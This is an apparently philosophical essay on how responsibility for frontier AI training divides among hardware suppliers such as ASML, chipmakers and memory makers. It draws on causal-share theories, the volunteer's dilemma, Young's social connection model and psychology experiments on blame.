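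An act either passes the test or fails it. To get degrees, Braham and van Hees count the sufficient sets in which each act was critical, meaning the set would not have been sufficient without it. They then divide each count by the total for all the acts, so the shares add up to 1 and each walker gets 1/3.

In the memory example, three combinations provide at least 60 percent of the world's HBM: SK Hynix with Samsung, SK Hynix with Micron, and all three companies together. SK Hynix is critical in every combination. Samsung and Micron are critical in only one each, because either can leave the group of three without bringing it below 60 percent. Their shares of these five critical positions are therefore 3/5 for SK Hynix and 1/5 each for Samsung and Micron.

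The usual form of the NESS test considers only sets with no superfluous members. Braham and van Hees reject this restriction because of cases such as a five-member committee that passes a proposal if either member 1 or at least three of the other four vote for it. If all five vote for it, member 1 gets only 1/13 under the restriction and each of the others gets 3/13, even though member 1 can do alone what takes three of the others. Without the restriction, member 1 gets 11/23 and each of the others gets 3/23.

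The same method works for the seven firms in the earlier example if all seven sold but only one designer and one memory maker were needed. A monopolist is critical whenever the other monopolist is present with at least one of the two designers and at least one of the three memory makers, which gives 3 × 7 = 21 sets. A designer is critical in 7 sets and a memory maker in 3. The total is 2 × 21 + 2 × 7 + 3 × 3 = 65, so each monopolist's share is 21/65 (0.32), each designer's is 7/65 (0.11), and each memory maker's is 3/65 (0.05). The firms rank in the same order as under the Shapley value, but their shares differ less.

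However, only acts that took place count. If just one designer and one memory maker had sold, the four sellers would each get 1/4, no matter how many backups there were.

Braham and van Hees also have an answer to the problem of mergers. Suppose three firms each dump a different toxin into a river, and any one of the toxins would kill all the fish. Each firm's share is 1/3. One firm then takes over another and dumps both toxins. The simple count gives the two remaining firms 1/2 each, although the river contains the same poison as before. Braham and van Hees recommend counting the acts separately and adding up each firm's acts, which gives the merged firm 2/3 and the other firm 1/3. If ASML's and Cymer's work counted as separate acts, ASML's purchase of Cymer would no longer shift responsibility onto the memory makers.

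But this result depends on what counts as one act. SK Hynix's share is 3/5 if its whole output is a single act. If each percentage point of world output is a separate act, all the acts are interchangeable, and SK Hynix's share equals its share of output, or about half. Braham and van Hees assume that there is one appropriate way to list the acts. For hardware, this is as doubtful as the assumption that there are exactly four stages.

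They do not treat causal shares as shares of responsibility. Suppose a junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner, and a senior officer who could have overruled him stays silent. The two officers have equal causal shares, but the senior officer is more responsible because he had more authority.

A person may deserve blame without contributing causally to a harm. Suppose three committee members vote for a harmful proposal that needs 51 votes. A has 35 votes, B has 20 and C has 15. A and B have enough without C, and C could not have reached 51 with just one of them, so C's vote fails the NESS test. Braham and van Hees note that one could still blame C, who supported a foreseeable harm and was just lucky in how the others voted.

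*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) includes two formulas that go further, making everyone who votes for the bad option fully responsible, regardless of how the others voted, because each risked casting the deciding vote. This is an attractive way to judge memory makers, which may not know what their rivals are selling when they sign a contract. But it judges them by the risk they took, which seems closer to blame than to responsibility for what happened.

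### Closeness to necessity or closeness to sufficiency

Chockler and Halpern measure how close an act came to being necessary. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs argue that, for judging responsibility, we should ask how close it came to being sufficient. In their main examples, it takes ten units of a chemical to wipe out a species of fish:

- Company A dumps nine units and company B dumps one. Both are necessary, so a measure of necessity gives them the same score, but A seems more responsible.
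- Company A dumps ten units by itself, or A and B dump five each. A is necessary either way, but it seems more responsible when its own ten units were enough.
- Two companies dump ten units each, or three do. A third company moves the other two further from being necessary, but it doesn't seem to make them any less responsible.

Measuring closeness to sufficiency gives the result they want in all three comparisons. They add that causes help us predict things. Anyone who learns that A dumped ten units can predict that the fish will die, however many other companies also dumped chemicals.

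Zimmerman could reply to the first example that dumping nine units is worse conduct than dumping one, so A might deserve more blame than B without being more responsible for the extinction. The third example is more convincing, and Zimmerman agrees with Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs about it.

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs still give necessity some weight. They think that being able to prevent a death adds to an agent's blame, but that being close to having this ability does not. In Hardy Victim, either assassin could have saved V by not shooting, whereas in Two Assassins neither could. If a third assassin had joined the pair in Two Assassins, each would have been further from being necessary, but no less responsible. If A could also have stopped B from shooting, A would be more responsible, although his own shot would be no closer to being necessary.

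If they are right, it matters whether a supplier could have stopped the training, but not whether a memory maker had one perfect substitute or ten. This conflicts with any theory on which responsibility falls steadily as the number of substitutes grows.

Braham and van Hees add that being unable to prevent an outcome is not a complete excuse. Suppose one litre of a toxin kills all the fish in a river, and one firm dumps two litres while another dumps half a litre. The second firm could not have killed the fish alone or saved them, but by Braham and van Hees's measure it still made a fifth of the causal contribution.

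Closeness to sufficiency is difficult to apply to hardware. Nine units of a chemical are closer to ten than one unit is, but lithography machines and memory stacks have no common unit.

Philosophers usually handle this with probabilities. Suppose the other three stages are certain to be supplied, but there is only a 50 percent chance that anyone will supply lithography. ASML's sale of its machines then makes training certain, while a sale of memory leaves the chance of training at 50 percent. Lithography therefore comes closer to being sufficient.

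If instead everyone knew that ASML would sell and the memory supply was in doubt, memory would come closer to being sufficient, even though nobody could replace ASML. ASML's role would then be similar to that of oxygen in the forest fire example in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025). The fire can't start without oxygen, but oxygen is always there, so lightning comes much closer to being sufficient. It would be strange if ASML could reduce its responsibility by being a more dependable supplier. The sufficiency view works well for rivers, where the contributions are of the same kind, but it does not give a satisfactory ranking of the hardware stages.

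### The case against degrees of causation

Some philosophers think this dispute has no answer because causation does not come in degrees. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, gives the example of a cook who makes a dish with black beans and a little cilantro. The beans are the larger contribution, but any other beans would have done, whereas no other herb could have replaced the cilantro. Sartorio thinks that both ingredients contributed, but that it makes no sense to ask which contributed more, all things considered.

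A memory maker that fills a large order but has two capable rivals is like the beans, while the maker of a small valve that nobody else can produce is like the cilantro.

Sartorio is mainly interested in the ethics of war. Some theorists argue that attacking civilians is wrong because they contribute very little to an unjust war. If causal contributions have no size, the difference between civilians and soldiers has to come from something else.

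The bean dish example may prove less than Sartorio thinks, though. It could just show that "contributed more" has two sensible meanings. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs give this response and argue that only one of the meanings is useful for judging responsibility.

Baron and colleagues have an argument that does not depend on a conflict. If someone claims that one act was more of a cause than another, we can ask why. The answer will always cite another fact, such as that the act made the outcome more likely or was harder to do without. That fact can explain the difference in responsibility directly. They call this "cutting out the middleman".

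In one of their cases, taken from Sartorio, several people each pour ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of one person's liquid pollutes the water, but all except one drop of another's evaporates. The first person is more to blame because he caused more of the pollution, and there is no need to add that he was "more of a cause" of it. In another case, one company director loses a million dollars through mild carelessness, and a second loses a hundred thousand through gross negligence. If the second director is more liable for the company's bankruptcy, it is because that director was more negligent.

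Baron and colleagues argue that degrees of causation are impossible as well as unnecessary. They imagine that, of their paper's five authors, one had the main idea but did almost no work, another put in the most hours on chores anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the text. Each of these facts matters for some purpose, so an overall degree of causation would have to combine them into a single ranking.

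The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can satisfy four modest conditions at once. The method must work for any set of rankings. If one item is ahead of another in every ranking, it must also be ahead overall. The overall order of two items must not depend on how a third one ranks. No single ranking may always decide the result.

Three invented rankings of hardware suppliers illustrate the difficulty:

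| Ranking | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of replacement | Lithography | Memory | Design |
| Closeness to the training | Memory | Design | Lithography |
| Revenue from the programme | Design | Lithography | Memory |

Lithography ranks above memory in two of the three rankings, memory above design in two, and design above lithography in two. If the majority of rankings decides, the order is a cycle and no supplier ranks first.

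Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only the order of the items, so averaging the three features might avoid it if all three could be measured on a common scale. But nobody has proposed a convincing way to weigh a year of delay in replacing a supplier against being one step closer to the training.

The argument may also prove too much. Responsibility, too, seems to depend on several features, so the same reasoning could show that nobody is more responsible overall than anybody else. Baron and colleagues answer that we don't usually combine legal, moral and other kinds of responsibility into one. Yet they assume in their own argument that whoever deserves the most punishment is the most responsible overall. The argument about the middleman is safer because it doesn't rely on Arrow's theorem.

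### Shares without degrees of causation

The partial-cause account makes A less responsible in Hardy Victim because he did only part of the killing. If causation has no degrees, nobody can do part of a killing, and the account loses its reason for reducing A's responsibility. Zimmerman would be right about that premise, but he would still need an argument from it to full responsibility. Braham and van Hees's fractions would correctly count sufficient sets, but they would not measure how much anyone caused.

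Weighting by replaceability could still be defended on grounds other than degrees of causation. Baron and colleagues describe three bullies, one of whom is the ringleader. The others would not have started without him, so it is reasonable to think him the most culpable, even if he was no more of a cause. Similarly, someone could hold ASML more responsible simply because the training would have been harder without it. But they would have to explain why this matters morally, since they could no longer say that ASML caused more of the training. That is difficult in cases like the shopkeeper who sells a rifle to a murderer, where it seems irrelevant whether the shop next door was open.

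Other ways of dividing costs do not depend on degrees of causation. Four suppliers could pay equal amounts into a compensation fund because none of them has a good reason to pay less than the rest. A government could instead charge the most to the supplier that can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, to give that supplier a reason to do so. If a chip designer could add a safeguard for one million euros and a memory maker would need ten million for the same effect, the government has a reason to charge the designer more, even if the memory maker contributed more to the training.

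## What one contributor can prevent by refusing

If ASML came to believe that frontier training wrongly puts people at risk, it would need to know what refusing to ship its next machine could prevent. It could decide whether to ship without working out its share of responsibility for past sales.

### The reversal between causing and preventing

Either assassin in Hardy Victim can save V by holding fire, but in Two Assassins both have to.

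The same is true of AI hardware. Closing any one of the four stages stops frontier training, but if several firms could each supply a stage, all of them have to refuse to close it. In the earlier example of seven firms, either the lithography company or the chipmaker could stop the training alone. Closing the design stage would require both designers to refuse, and closing the memory stage would require all three memory makers to refuse.

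What a supplier can prevent by refusing also depends on how much it produces. SK Hynix alone could stop a programme that needs 60 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, while Samsung and Micron could stop it only by refusing together.

A necessary supplier can't say that its refusal would change nothing. Yglesias (2022), in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, saw ASML as a possible solution to the problem of regulating AI researchers who work all over the world, because their chips depend on ASML's machines.

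If every supplier refuses a "fair share", together they prevent no more training runs than one supplier would by making the same cut alone. Suppose every run needs all four suppliers, and each can support 100 runs a year. If one supplier cuts its output by a quarter, 75 runs can go ahead. If all four make that cut, 75 runs can still go ahead, so the other three cuts prevent no more runs.

A necessary supplier can hope that another will refuse first. Once the chipmaker has refused, the lithography company prevents nothing more by refusing too.

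### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann 1985) models this kind of situation. Suppose n firms each decide whether to refuse, without knowing what the others will do. If at least one refuses, every firm gains b, but each firm that refuses also loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody refuses, no firm gains or loses anything.

A firm's best choice depends on what the others do. If all the others sell, refusing is better because the firm gets b − c instead of nothing. If at least one other firm refuses, selling is better because the firm gets b instead of b − c.

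The game has n equilibria in which exactly one firm refuses. In an equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. But Diekmann (1993) notes that players usually can't reach these equilibria without coordination, because each would prefer someone else to volunteer.

There is also an equilibrium in which every firm sells with the same probability, q. A firm will leave its choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to it on average. Refusing is worth b − c. Selling is worth b unless the other n − 1 firms all sell too, which has probability q^(n−1). So

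b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1)),

which gives q^(n−1) = c/b, and therefore q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody refuses is the chance that all n firms sell:

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If refusing costs half of what prevention is worth to each firm, the results are:

| Firms that could each stop the training | Chance that a given firm refuses | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
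| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 21% | 40% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

Adding firms that could prevent the harm makes the harm more likely. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that the chance that nobody volunteers rises with the size of the group, even when only one volunteer has to bear the cost.

This is a prediction about self-interested firms, but it doesn't excuse any of them. A firm that sells in this equilibrium knows there is a 50 percent chance that nobody else will refuse, however many other suppliers there are.

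### Where real suppliers differ from the model

In the model, b includes only what prevention is worth to the firm itself. If each of four firms counted the benefit to everyone at risk, c/b might be 1/1,000 instead of 1/2, and the chance that nobody refuses would fall to 1 in 10,000. But a firm that thinks the risk is small may value prevention at less than c, in which case it will never refuse.

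The model also assumes that refusing costs every firm the same. If the costs differ, the equilibrium is strange, because the firm with the higher cost refuses more often. Suppose refusing would cost one firm 0.2b and another 0.8b. The first is indifferent between selling and refusing only if the second sells with probability 0.2, and the second is indifferent only if the first sells with probability 0.8. The first firm therefore refuses 20 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. Two firms that knew each other's costs seem more likely to expect the firm with the lower cost to refuse.

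If the memory maker refuses, the other three suppliers can't sell for frontier training either, so they don't protect that revenue by waiting for another firm to refuse. The cost c should therefore include only what the refusing firm alone would lose, such as penalties for breaking contracts. Sales that a firm would lose no matter who refused reduce b instead. If this makes b negative, the firm would rather nobody refused.

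Refusal may also fail because a rival takes the firm's place. If there is an 80 percent chance that a rival would replace a designer, refusing is worth only 0.2b to the designer on average, which is less than a cost of 0.5b, so it will sell. In the seven-firm example, this could leave only the lithography company and the chipmaker in the game, with a 25 percent chance that neither refuses. The result depends on how many firms have a veto, which may be fewer than the number of stages.

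Real firms can often see what the others do. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, points out that players then have to choose how long to wait, hoping that someone else will volunteer first, while the delay harms them all. ASML and TSMC could each wait for years while the training continued.

### The block on EUV sales to China

The closest real case of someone cutting off the supply of lithography machines is the block on EUV sales to China since 2019, although governments, not ASML, made that decision. According to Techzine's *How close is China's EUV project to eliminating ASML's monopoly?*, the block began with a machine that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered in 2018.

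ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China. In 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that one might be operating there. ASML replied that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing, so one could hardly run without its knowledge. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that nobody has published evidence for Lutnick's claim.

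Chinese factories, which lack ASML's EUV machines, are still at 7 nm. No other toolmaker had to withhold EUV machines to keep them there, because ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, never managed to build a commercial one. This is good evidence that one firm's absence can be enough to block access to a technology.

But China continued to import ASML's older DUV machines, about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024 by the AI Futures Project's count. The Dutch government tightened controls on these machines in 2023, but Chinese companies can still buy one model capable of 7 nm production. In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, opposed an American bill that could end all of ASML's business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

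Keeping lithography machines out of a country does not cut its chip designers off from lithography if they can have their chips made abroad. Huawei, for example, could buy chips from TSMC until it lost access in September 2020. A supplier that wanted to stop a particular developer would therefore also have to consider whether its other customers would supply that developer.

China responded by trying to build its own machine. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, warned in 2023 that the restrictions were forcing Chinese companies to innovate. By 2025 a state-backed project had a prototype in Shenzhen, built with help from former ASML engineers who reportedly worked under aliases. The builders salvaged parts from older ASML machines, and about 100 recent graduates worked on reverse-engineering components. The prototype reportedly produces EUV light but is far from producing working chips.

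A supplier's veto can last for years, but using it gives the buyer a reason to replace the supplier. Chinese chipmakers have shown little interest in domestic lithography tools when they could buy ASML's. Refusing therefore produces a delay, whose length has to be forecast, and the value of b depends on what people can do with the extra time.

The block is weaker evidence of what a broader refusal would cost ASML. The company has said that the export curbs would not materially hurt its results, because demand elsewhere makes up for the lost sales. If it refused to sell to anyone who supplied frontier training, it would lose much of that other demand too.

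### Iris Marion Young's social connection model

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young asked what people should do about harms that arise in supply chains much longer than this one. Her main example was clothing made in sweatshops. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) recounts that the American retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A manager who abuses workers is to blame for the abuse. But retailers and shoppers also help keep the system going, although nobody can trace a particular worker's injury to a particular purchase.

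Young kept blame for people like the manager, and called this the "liability model". She added a "social connection model", under which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares a responsibility to help change it. This responsibility is mainly about the future, and people can have it without deserving blame.

People share it, but not equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* lists four things that Young thought they should consider when deciding what to do:

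- *Power* is the capacity to change the system. ASML and TSMC have a great deal of it.
- *Privilege* is a favourable position in the system, which makes it easier to bear the cost of change. A designer with large profits from AI has more of it than a struggling component maker.
- *Interest* is a stake in seeing the system change. Young included victims here, so people at risk from frontier training would share the responsibility, for example by pressing governments to act.
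- *Collective ability* is access to organisations that can already coordinate people, such as unions or shareholder groups.

Weighting by replaceability comes close to measuring power, one of Young's four considerations. But the other three can favor a different division of responsibility, and she gave no formula for combining them. Someone could agree with all four and still be unsure whether ASML or Nvidia should do more.

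In *Responsibility & Global Labor Justice*, Young (2004) cites the philosopher Robert Goodin's idea that people may have to make up for others who neglect their responsibilities. With equal shares, by contrast, a supplier might think it had done enough once it had done its quarter, even if the others did nothing.

*Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism* (Sharma, 2025) applies Young's work to mining and labour in AI supply chains and finds that power is concentrated downstream, in multinational corporations. But upstream companies that never deal with the public hold some of the power to stop frontier training by refusing to supply it.

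One part of Young's model fits these companies badly. She thought people could meet their responsibility only by acting together, because "No one of us can do this on our own." That is true of a shopper who stops buying a brand of shoes, but a supplier with a veto could do it alone. If ASML called for an industry agreement while still selling the machines, it would follow Young's recommendation but neglect the more effective option of refusing to sell.

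Young also thought that people can't get rid of their responsibility by withdrawing. This is more plausible for ASML, since the machines it has already sold would keep printing chips. To prevent that, it might have to stop servicing them too.

Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, think Young gave up on blame too quickly. She assumed that people are liable only if there would have been less harm without them. They reply that redundant contributors can be liable too, like ten people who push a rock onto a car when any five could have done it. On their account, it matters more whether someone could have foreseen the harm and avoided contributing to it without great sacrifice. This objection is especially strong for AI hardware, which has few main suppliers, each able to find out a good deal about where its products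 go.

Gunnemyr argues in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* that Young's four considerations all concern people's capacity to change things. If capacity matters so much to what people should do, it is odd that Young's model assigns responsibility only to participants in the system. The Dutch government doesn't make lithography machines, but it can stop ASML from exporting them. If frontier training is wrong, the government's reason to act hardly depends on whether it counts as a participant.

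### Who should refuse first, and who should pay

If one refusal is enough, it seems wasteful for any firm to refuse except the one that would lose least by refusing. Agreeing in advance on the order in which firms should refuse would also solve the volunteer's dilemma, as long as the first firm on the list kept its word.

The choice of who should refuse first should depend on how long each refusal would delay the training, as well as on its cost. Suppose that refusing would cost a memory maker 12 and delay the training by one year, until someone replaced it. Refusing would cost the lithography company 30 but delay the training by ten years. The cost per year of delay is 12 for the memory maker and only 3 for the lithography company, so the lithography company should probably refuse first.

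A firm could try to move down the list of who should refuse first by making its own refusal more expensive, for instance by signing long contracts with heavy penalties. Costs it took on for this reason shouldn't count. If the first firm keeps selling, the next one has to refuse, because being lower on the list doesn't make it permissible to contribute to a grave wrong that the firm could stop.

The other suppliers might owe the lithography company compensation, although one objection is that nobody deserves to be paid for ceasing to take part in a wrong. Suppose four people start a fire together, and one burns his hands putting it out. The others seem to owe him something for the burns, but not for whatever he hoped to gain from the fire. Similarly, the other suppliers might owe the company a share of the 30 that it alone lost by refusing, but nothing for its lost sales to frontier training.

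They could split the 30 equally, with each of the four bearing 7.5, or in proportion to their past profits from AI, following the "beneficiary pays" principle from debates about climate change. If those profits were 10 for lithography, 20 for fabrication, 60 for design and 30 for memory, they would bear 2.5, 5, 15 and 7.5. The suppliers chose to make the sales, so critics' objection that people often can't control whether they benefit is weak here.

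Sharing costs would also make a refusal more likely. In Diekmann's game with four firms and c/b of 1/2, suppose the firms agree to split the cost of every refusal equally. A firm that refuses then bears only a quarter of its own cost, so c/b falls from 1/2 to 1/8, and the chance that nobody refuses falls from about 40 percent to (1/8)^(4/3), or about 6 percent. The firms would need to bind themselves beforehand, because once one has refused, the others already have the benefit and no selfish reason to share the cost.

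## How people divide responsibility in experiments

Arguments about dividing responsibility often rely on judgments about cases, such as whether a surgeon deserves more credit than a nurse the hospital could easily have replaced. Philosophers mostly consult their own judgments, but psychologists and economists have asked ordinary people about similar cases, some of which have almost the same structure as the hardware supply chain.

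### A ship that needs three trades

Wu and Gerstenberg asked people to imagine villages that build ships. Each ship needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. A village may have several people in a trade, but any of them may be too busy to help. In every case, the village found someone from each trade and built its ship. Participants then rated how responsible each of the three workers was for the ship, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

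The trades correspond to the hardware stages, and the carpenters who didn't help correspond to backup suppliers. Wu and Gerstenberg predicted that people would hold a carpenter less responsible the more likely it was that another carpenter would have stepped in. If there are n possible replacements, and replacement i would have agreed with probability pᵢ, then

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

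If the potential replacements decide independently, the probability that all of them would refuse is the product of their individual probabilities of refusing. Replaceability is one minus that product. With three replacements who would each agree with probability 0.75, it is 1 − 0.25³, or about 0.98. If each would agree with probability 0.25, it is 1 − 0.75³, or about 0.58.

The carpenter's score does not depend on how many blacksmiths or tailors there are. In this respect the model is like Lepora and Goodin's centrality and unlike the Shapley value.

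The first experiment had 100 participants. Half judged craftspeople, and half judged gears in a machine that needed one gear of each of three colours and had spares in case a gear was broken. Each contributor had between zero and three possible replacements. Wu and Gerstenberg did not tell participants how likely a replacement was to be free, so they used the probability that best fitted the ratings, which was 0.4 for people. The fitted model gives roughly these average ratings:

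| Possible replacements | Replaceability | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 77 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 70 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 66 |

The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.99 for people and 0.96 for gears. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because the model predicts only four different values and the probability it uses came from the same ratings. Participants also disagreed with one another, which the averages don't show. The model best described 32 of the 50 participants who judged people, but a rule that gives everyone the same rating fitted the other 18 better. One participant explained that the ship needs all three trades, so the three share its success equally, however many others were available.

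Those 18 participants could have given equal ratings for either of two reasons. Someone who thought all three craftspeople were fully responsible could rate each of them 100, and someone who thought each bore a third of the responsibility could rate each of them 33. The experiment therefore tests weighting by replaceability against both views, but it can't show which of the two a participant held.

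Even the participants who took account of replacements did so only mildly. If their ratings carried over to the earlier example of seven firms, three of which make memory, the lithography company would get 88 and a memory maker 70. The Shapley value gives the lithography company about 16 times the memory maker's share. The comparison is rough because slider ratings are not shares, but the average participant was much closer to treating contributors equally than to following the Shapley value.

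### Busy replacements and dependable contributors

People in the first experiment may simply have thought that anyone in a crowded trade matters less, without considering whether the others could have helped. Wu and Gerstenberg tested this with 100 new participants, who could also see how busy each replacement was. A craftsperson with four readily available replacements got an average rating of 63.3, and one with four busy replacements got 69.5. The number of replacements was the same, so participants must have considered how likely the replacements were to help.

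The difference is only about six points out of 100, though. Of the 50 participants who judged people, 26 were best described by the full model, 17 by equal ratings, and seven by a version that counted the replacements but ignored how busy they were. If people judge companies the same way, they would distinguish only slightly between a rival with spare capacity and a rival with none.

In a third experiment, 100 Stanford students also saw how busy the actual contributor had been before agreeing to help. Their ratings did not fit an existing theory that people hold someone more responsible when it is easy to imagine that person acting differently and changing the outcome. The theory oddly implies that a determined killer is less responsible than one who nearly changed his mind. The students instead gave higher ratings to gears that had been unlikely to break, and there was no clear effect either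 way for people. Some participants thought busy craftspeople would have put in less effort, while others thought they were busy because they were skilled.

On average, the students did not treat dependability as an excuse. This bears on the worry that a measure of closeness to sufficiency would assign ASML less responsibility because it is a more dependable supplier. The students did lower their ratings when a contributor was easier to replace, as participants did in the other two experiments.

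In all three experiments the ship always got built or the machine always worked, which limits what they can show about wrongdoing. Wu and Gerstenberg expect replaceability to reduce blame as it reduces credit, but they did not test this, and they note that people tend to make more extreme judgments when they blame than when they praise. Participants also rated gears in much the same way as people, although nobody thinks a gear deserves thanks. They may have been judging only causal roles in both cases, and Wu and Gerstenberg describe their model as one of causal responsibility.

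Participants also rated each contributor separately. The three craftspeople could each be rated 100, so the experiments do not show that people divide a fixed total of responsibility according to replaceability.

### When all must succeed and when one is enough

Other experiments varied whether a team needed everyone or only one person. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, had 69 people each play a game with three computer players. Each person had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. After each round, participants rated all four players' responsibility for the team's result from 0 to 10. Under one rule, the team won only if everyone came within two of the right answer. Under another, it won if anyone got the answer exactly right. Under a third, it won if the four players' errors added up to no more than six.

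Suppose that a round succeeds only if every player's error is two or less, and the errors are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Two players have failed, so neither could have saved the round alone. A test based only on whether a player made a difference gives both of them 0. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of them 5 out of a possible 10, because one change, the other player succeeding, would have made either of them decisive.

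That measure best predicted the ratings of 52 of the 69 participants. A rule that rates players by the size of their errors best predicted the ratings of the other 17, and the simple test of whether a player made a difference was the best predictor for nobody. Most participants thus treated redundancy as reducing responsibility without removing it. But participants tended to blame players more for larger errors even in rounds where the size of the error made no difference to the result.

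Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, argue that people judge responsibility by pivotality and criticality. *Pivotality* is how close someone's act came to making a difference, given what everyone else did. *Criticality* is how important the person seemed to the outcome before anyone acted. If a crowd watches an attack that any one of them could have stopped, and nobody helps, each bystander is pivotal however large the crowd is. But each is less critical in a larger crowd, which would explain why people feel less responsible when others could also help.

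In one experiment, 40 people judged game show contestants who each had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. The teams differed in size and in how many members had to succeed. Participants rated how critical one player was and then, after seeing the results, how responsible that player was.

A simple rule predicted the criticality ratings well, with a correlation of 0.97. It gives a criticality of 1 to any player whose success the team needs, and divides 1 equally among players who can stand in for one another. If a team needs C, D and either A or B, then C and D each have a criticality of 1, and A and B each have 1/2. A supply chain with one lithography company, one chipmaker and two designers has the same structure.

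Pivotality and criticality both affected the responsibility ratings:

- With criticality held constant, player A's average rating was 48 when two other players' results would have had to change before A's could matter. It was 58 when one would have had to change, and 82 or 90 when A's result was already decisive.
- With A two changes away from being decisive, the average rating rose from 31 to 54 when A was more critical. With A one change away, it rose from 25 to 66.

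A formula that combined pivotality and criticality had a correlation of 0.90 with the responsibility ratings, compared with 0.77 for pivotality alone and 0.67 for criticality alone.

Lagnado and colleagues also describe their earlier experiment testing whether people divide a fixed amount of blame. The team again needed C, D and either A or B to succeed, and it lost after three of the four players failed. Observers blamed A less when B was the one who succeeded than when C was. If they had divided a fixed amount of blame equally among the three who failed, A would have received the same share in both cases. But when B succeeded, the team did not need A to succeed as well.

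Under the rule for criticality, the scores of four monopolists in a supply chain depend on how the outcome is described. If the outcome is that a developer trains a model, the developer needs all four of them, so each has a criticality of 1. If the outcome is that nobody stops the training, any one of them could have stopped it by refusing, so each has a criticality of 1/4. People might therefore hold a supplier more responsible for helping with the training than for failing to prevent it, although both descriptions refer to the same sale. Lagnado and colleagues did not test this, but anyone surveying people about AI suppliers would need to word the questions carefully.

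### Two people and a backup

In *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution* (2022), the economist Florian Engl tested cases similar to those of the assassins. At a laboratory in Cologne, 99 people read about two people whose choices caused an unspecified event, X. When X required both choices, as in Hardy Victim, 58 percent called Person A "very" responsible, compared with 35 percent when either choice would have been enough, as in Two Assassins.

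The partial-cause account implies the opposite ranking of the two cases, and Zimmerman would hold A equally responsible in both. Still, only 6 percent said that A was not responsible at all when either choice would have been enough on its own.

Engl also asked 39 of the participants about a case in which Person A brought X about, and Person B would have had to choose only if A had acted differently. When B would probably have prevented X, 87 percent called A very responsible. When B would probably have brought X about anyway, 41 percent did. In this second case, there was a 90 percent chance that X would have happened without A's choice, but none of the 39 said that A had no responsibility.

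Engl paid participants if their answer matched the most common one in their session. The results therefore measure what people expected others to think, which may differ from their own views. X was also neither good nor bad, so the question was not clearly about blame.

### Companies that decide and companies that carry out

Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues studied how people blame companies in *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*. Their 144 participants read about an oil spill based on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, with the companies' names changed. One company made the decisions about installing a faulty rig, another installed it, and a third owned it. Participants rated each company's blame from 0 to 100, and later divided exactly 100 percent of the blame among the three.

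| Company's role | Average separate rating | Average share of 100 percent | Share in the real court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the decisions | 79 | 44 | 67 |
| Installed the rig | 61 | 32 | 30 |
| Owned the rig | 46 | 22 | 3 |

The separate ratings add up to 186, so participants did not treat blame as a fixed total until the researchers required them to. When they had to divide it, they kept nearly the same proportions. Scaled to total 100, the separate ratings are 42, 33 and 25, close to the shares they chose. Whether people in a survey appear to treat blame as a fixed total may therefore depend mostly on how the researcher asks the question. The participants' shares also fell in the same order as the court's, but some participants may have known about the ruling.

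In frontier training, the developer makes the decision and the hardware companies supply the equipment it needs. If people judged this case as they judged the oil spill, they would blame the developer most but would still blame the suppliers somewhat. The comparison is imperfect because the oil spill was an accident, and the company that installed the rig may not have known what could go wrong. Here we assume that the AI suppliers know what their products make possible.

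Gantman and colleagues suggest that people place less blame on those who carry out a decision because the decider could have found someone else to do it. That would fit Wu and Gerstenberg's model, but the oil spill experiment did not vary how easy it was to replace anyone. Participants may instead have been responding to power, since the company that made the decisions presumably paid the one that installed the rig.

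In another experiment, 164 people read about a company chairman who approves a programme purely for profit and a vice president who carries it out. When the programme harmed the environment, the chairman's average responsibility score was 73 and the vice president's was 64. When it helped the environment, the scores were 29 and 54. So whether the effect was good or bad mattered much more for the chairman. Gantman and colleagues take this to mean that people judge the person who carries out a decision less as a moral agent, even when they see that person as heavily involved. Because the scores changed with the outcome, the results for successful ships may not hold for harmful AI training.

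### When someone else would do it anyway

People's behaviour may also change when others can take their place. Wu and Gerstenberg describe an experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech, in which more people agreed to let a mouse be killed for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. Traders could tell themselves that someone else would make the deal if they didn't. But a market also differs from a private decision in other ways, such as needing the consent of a second person, who might seem to share the guilt.

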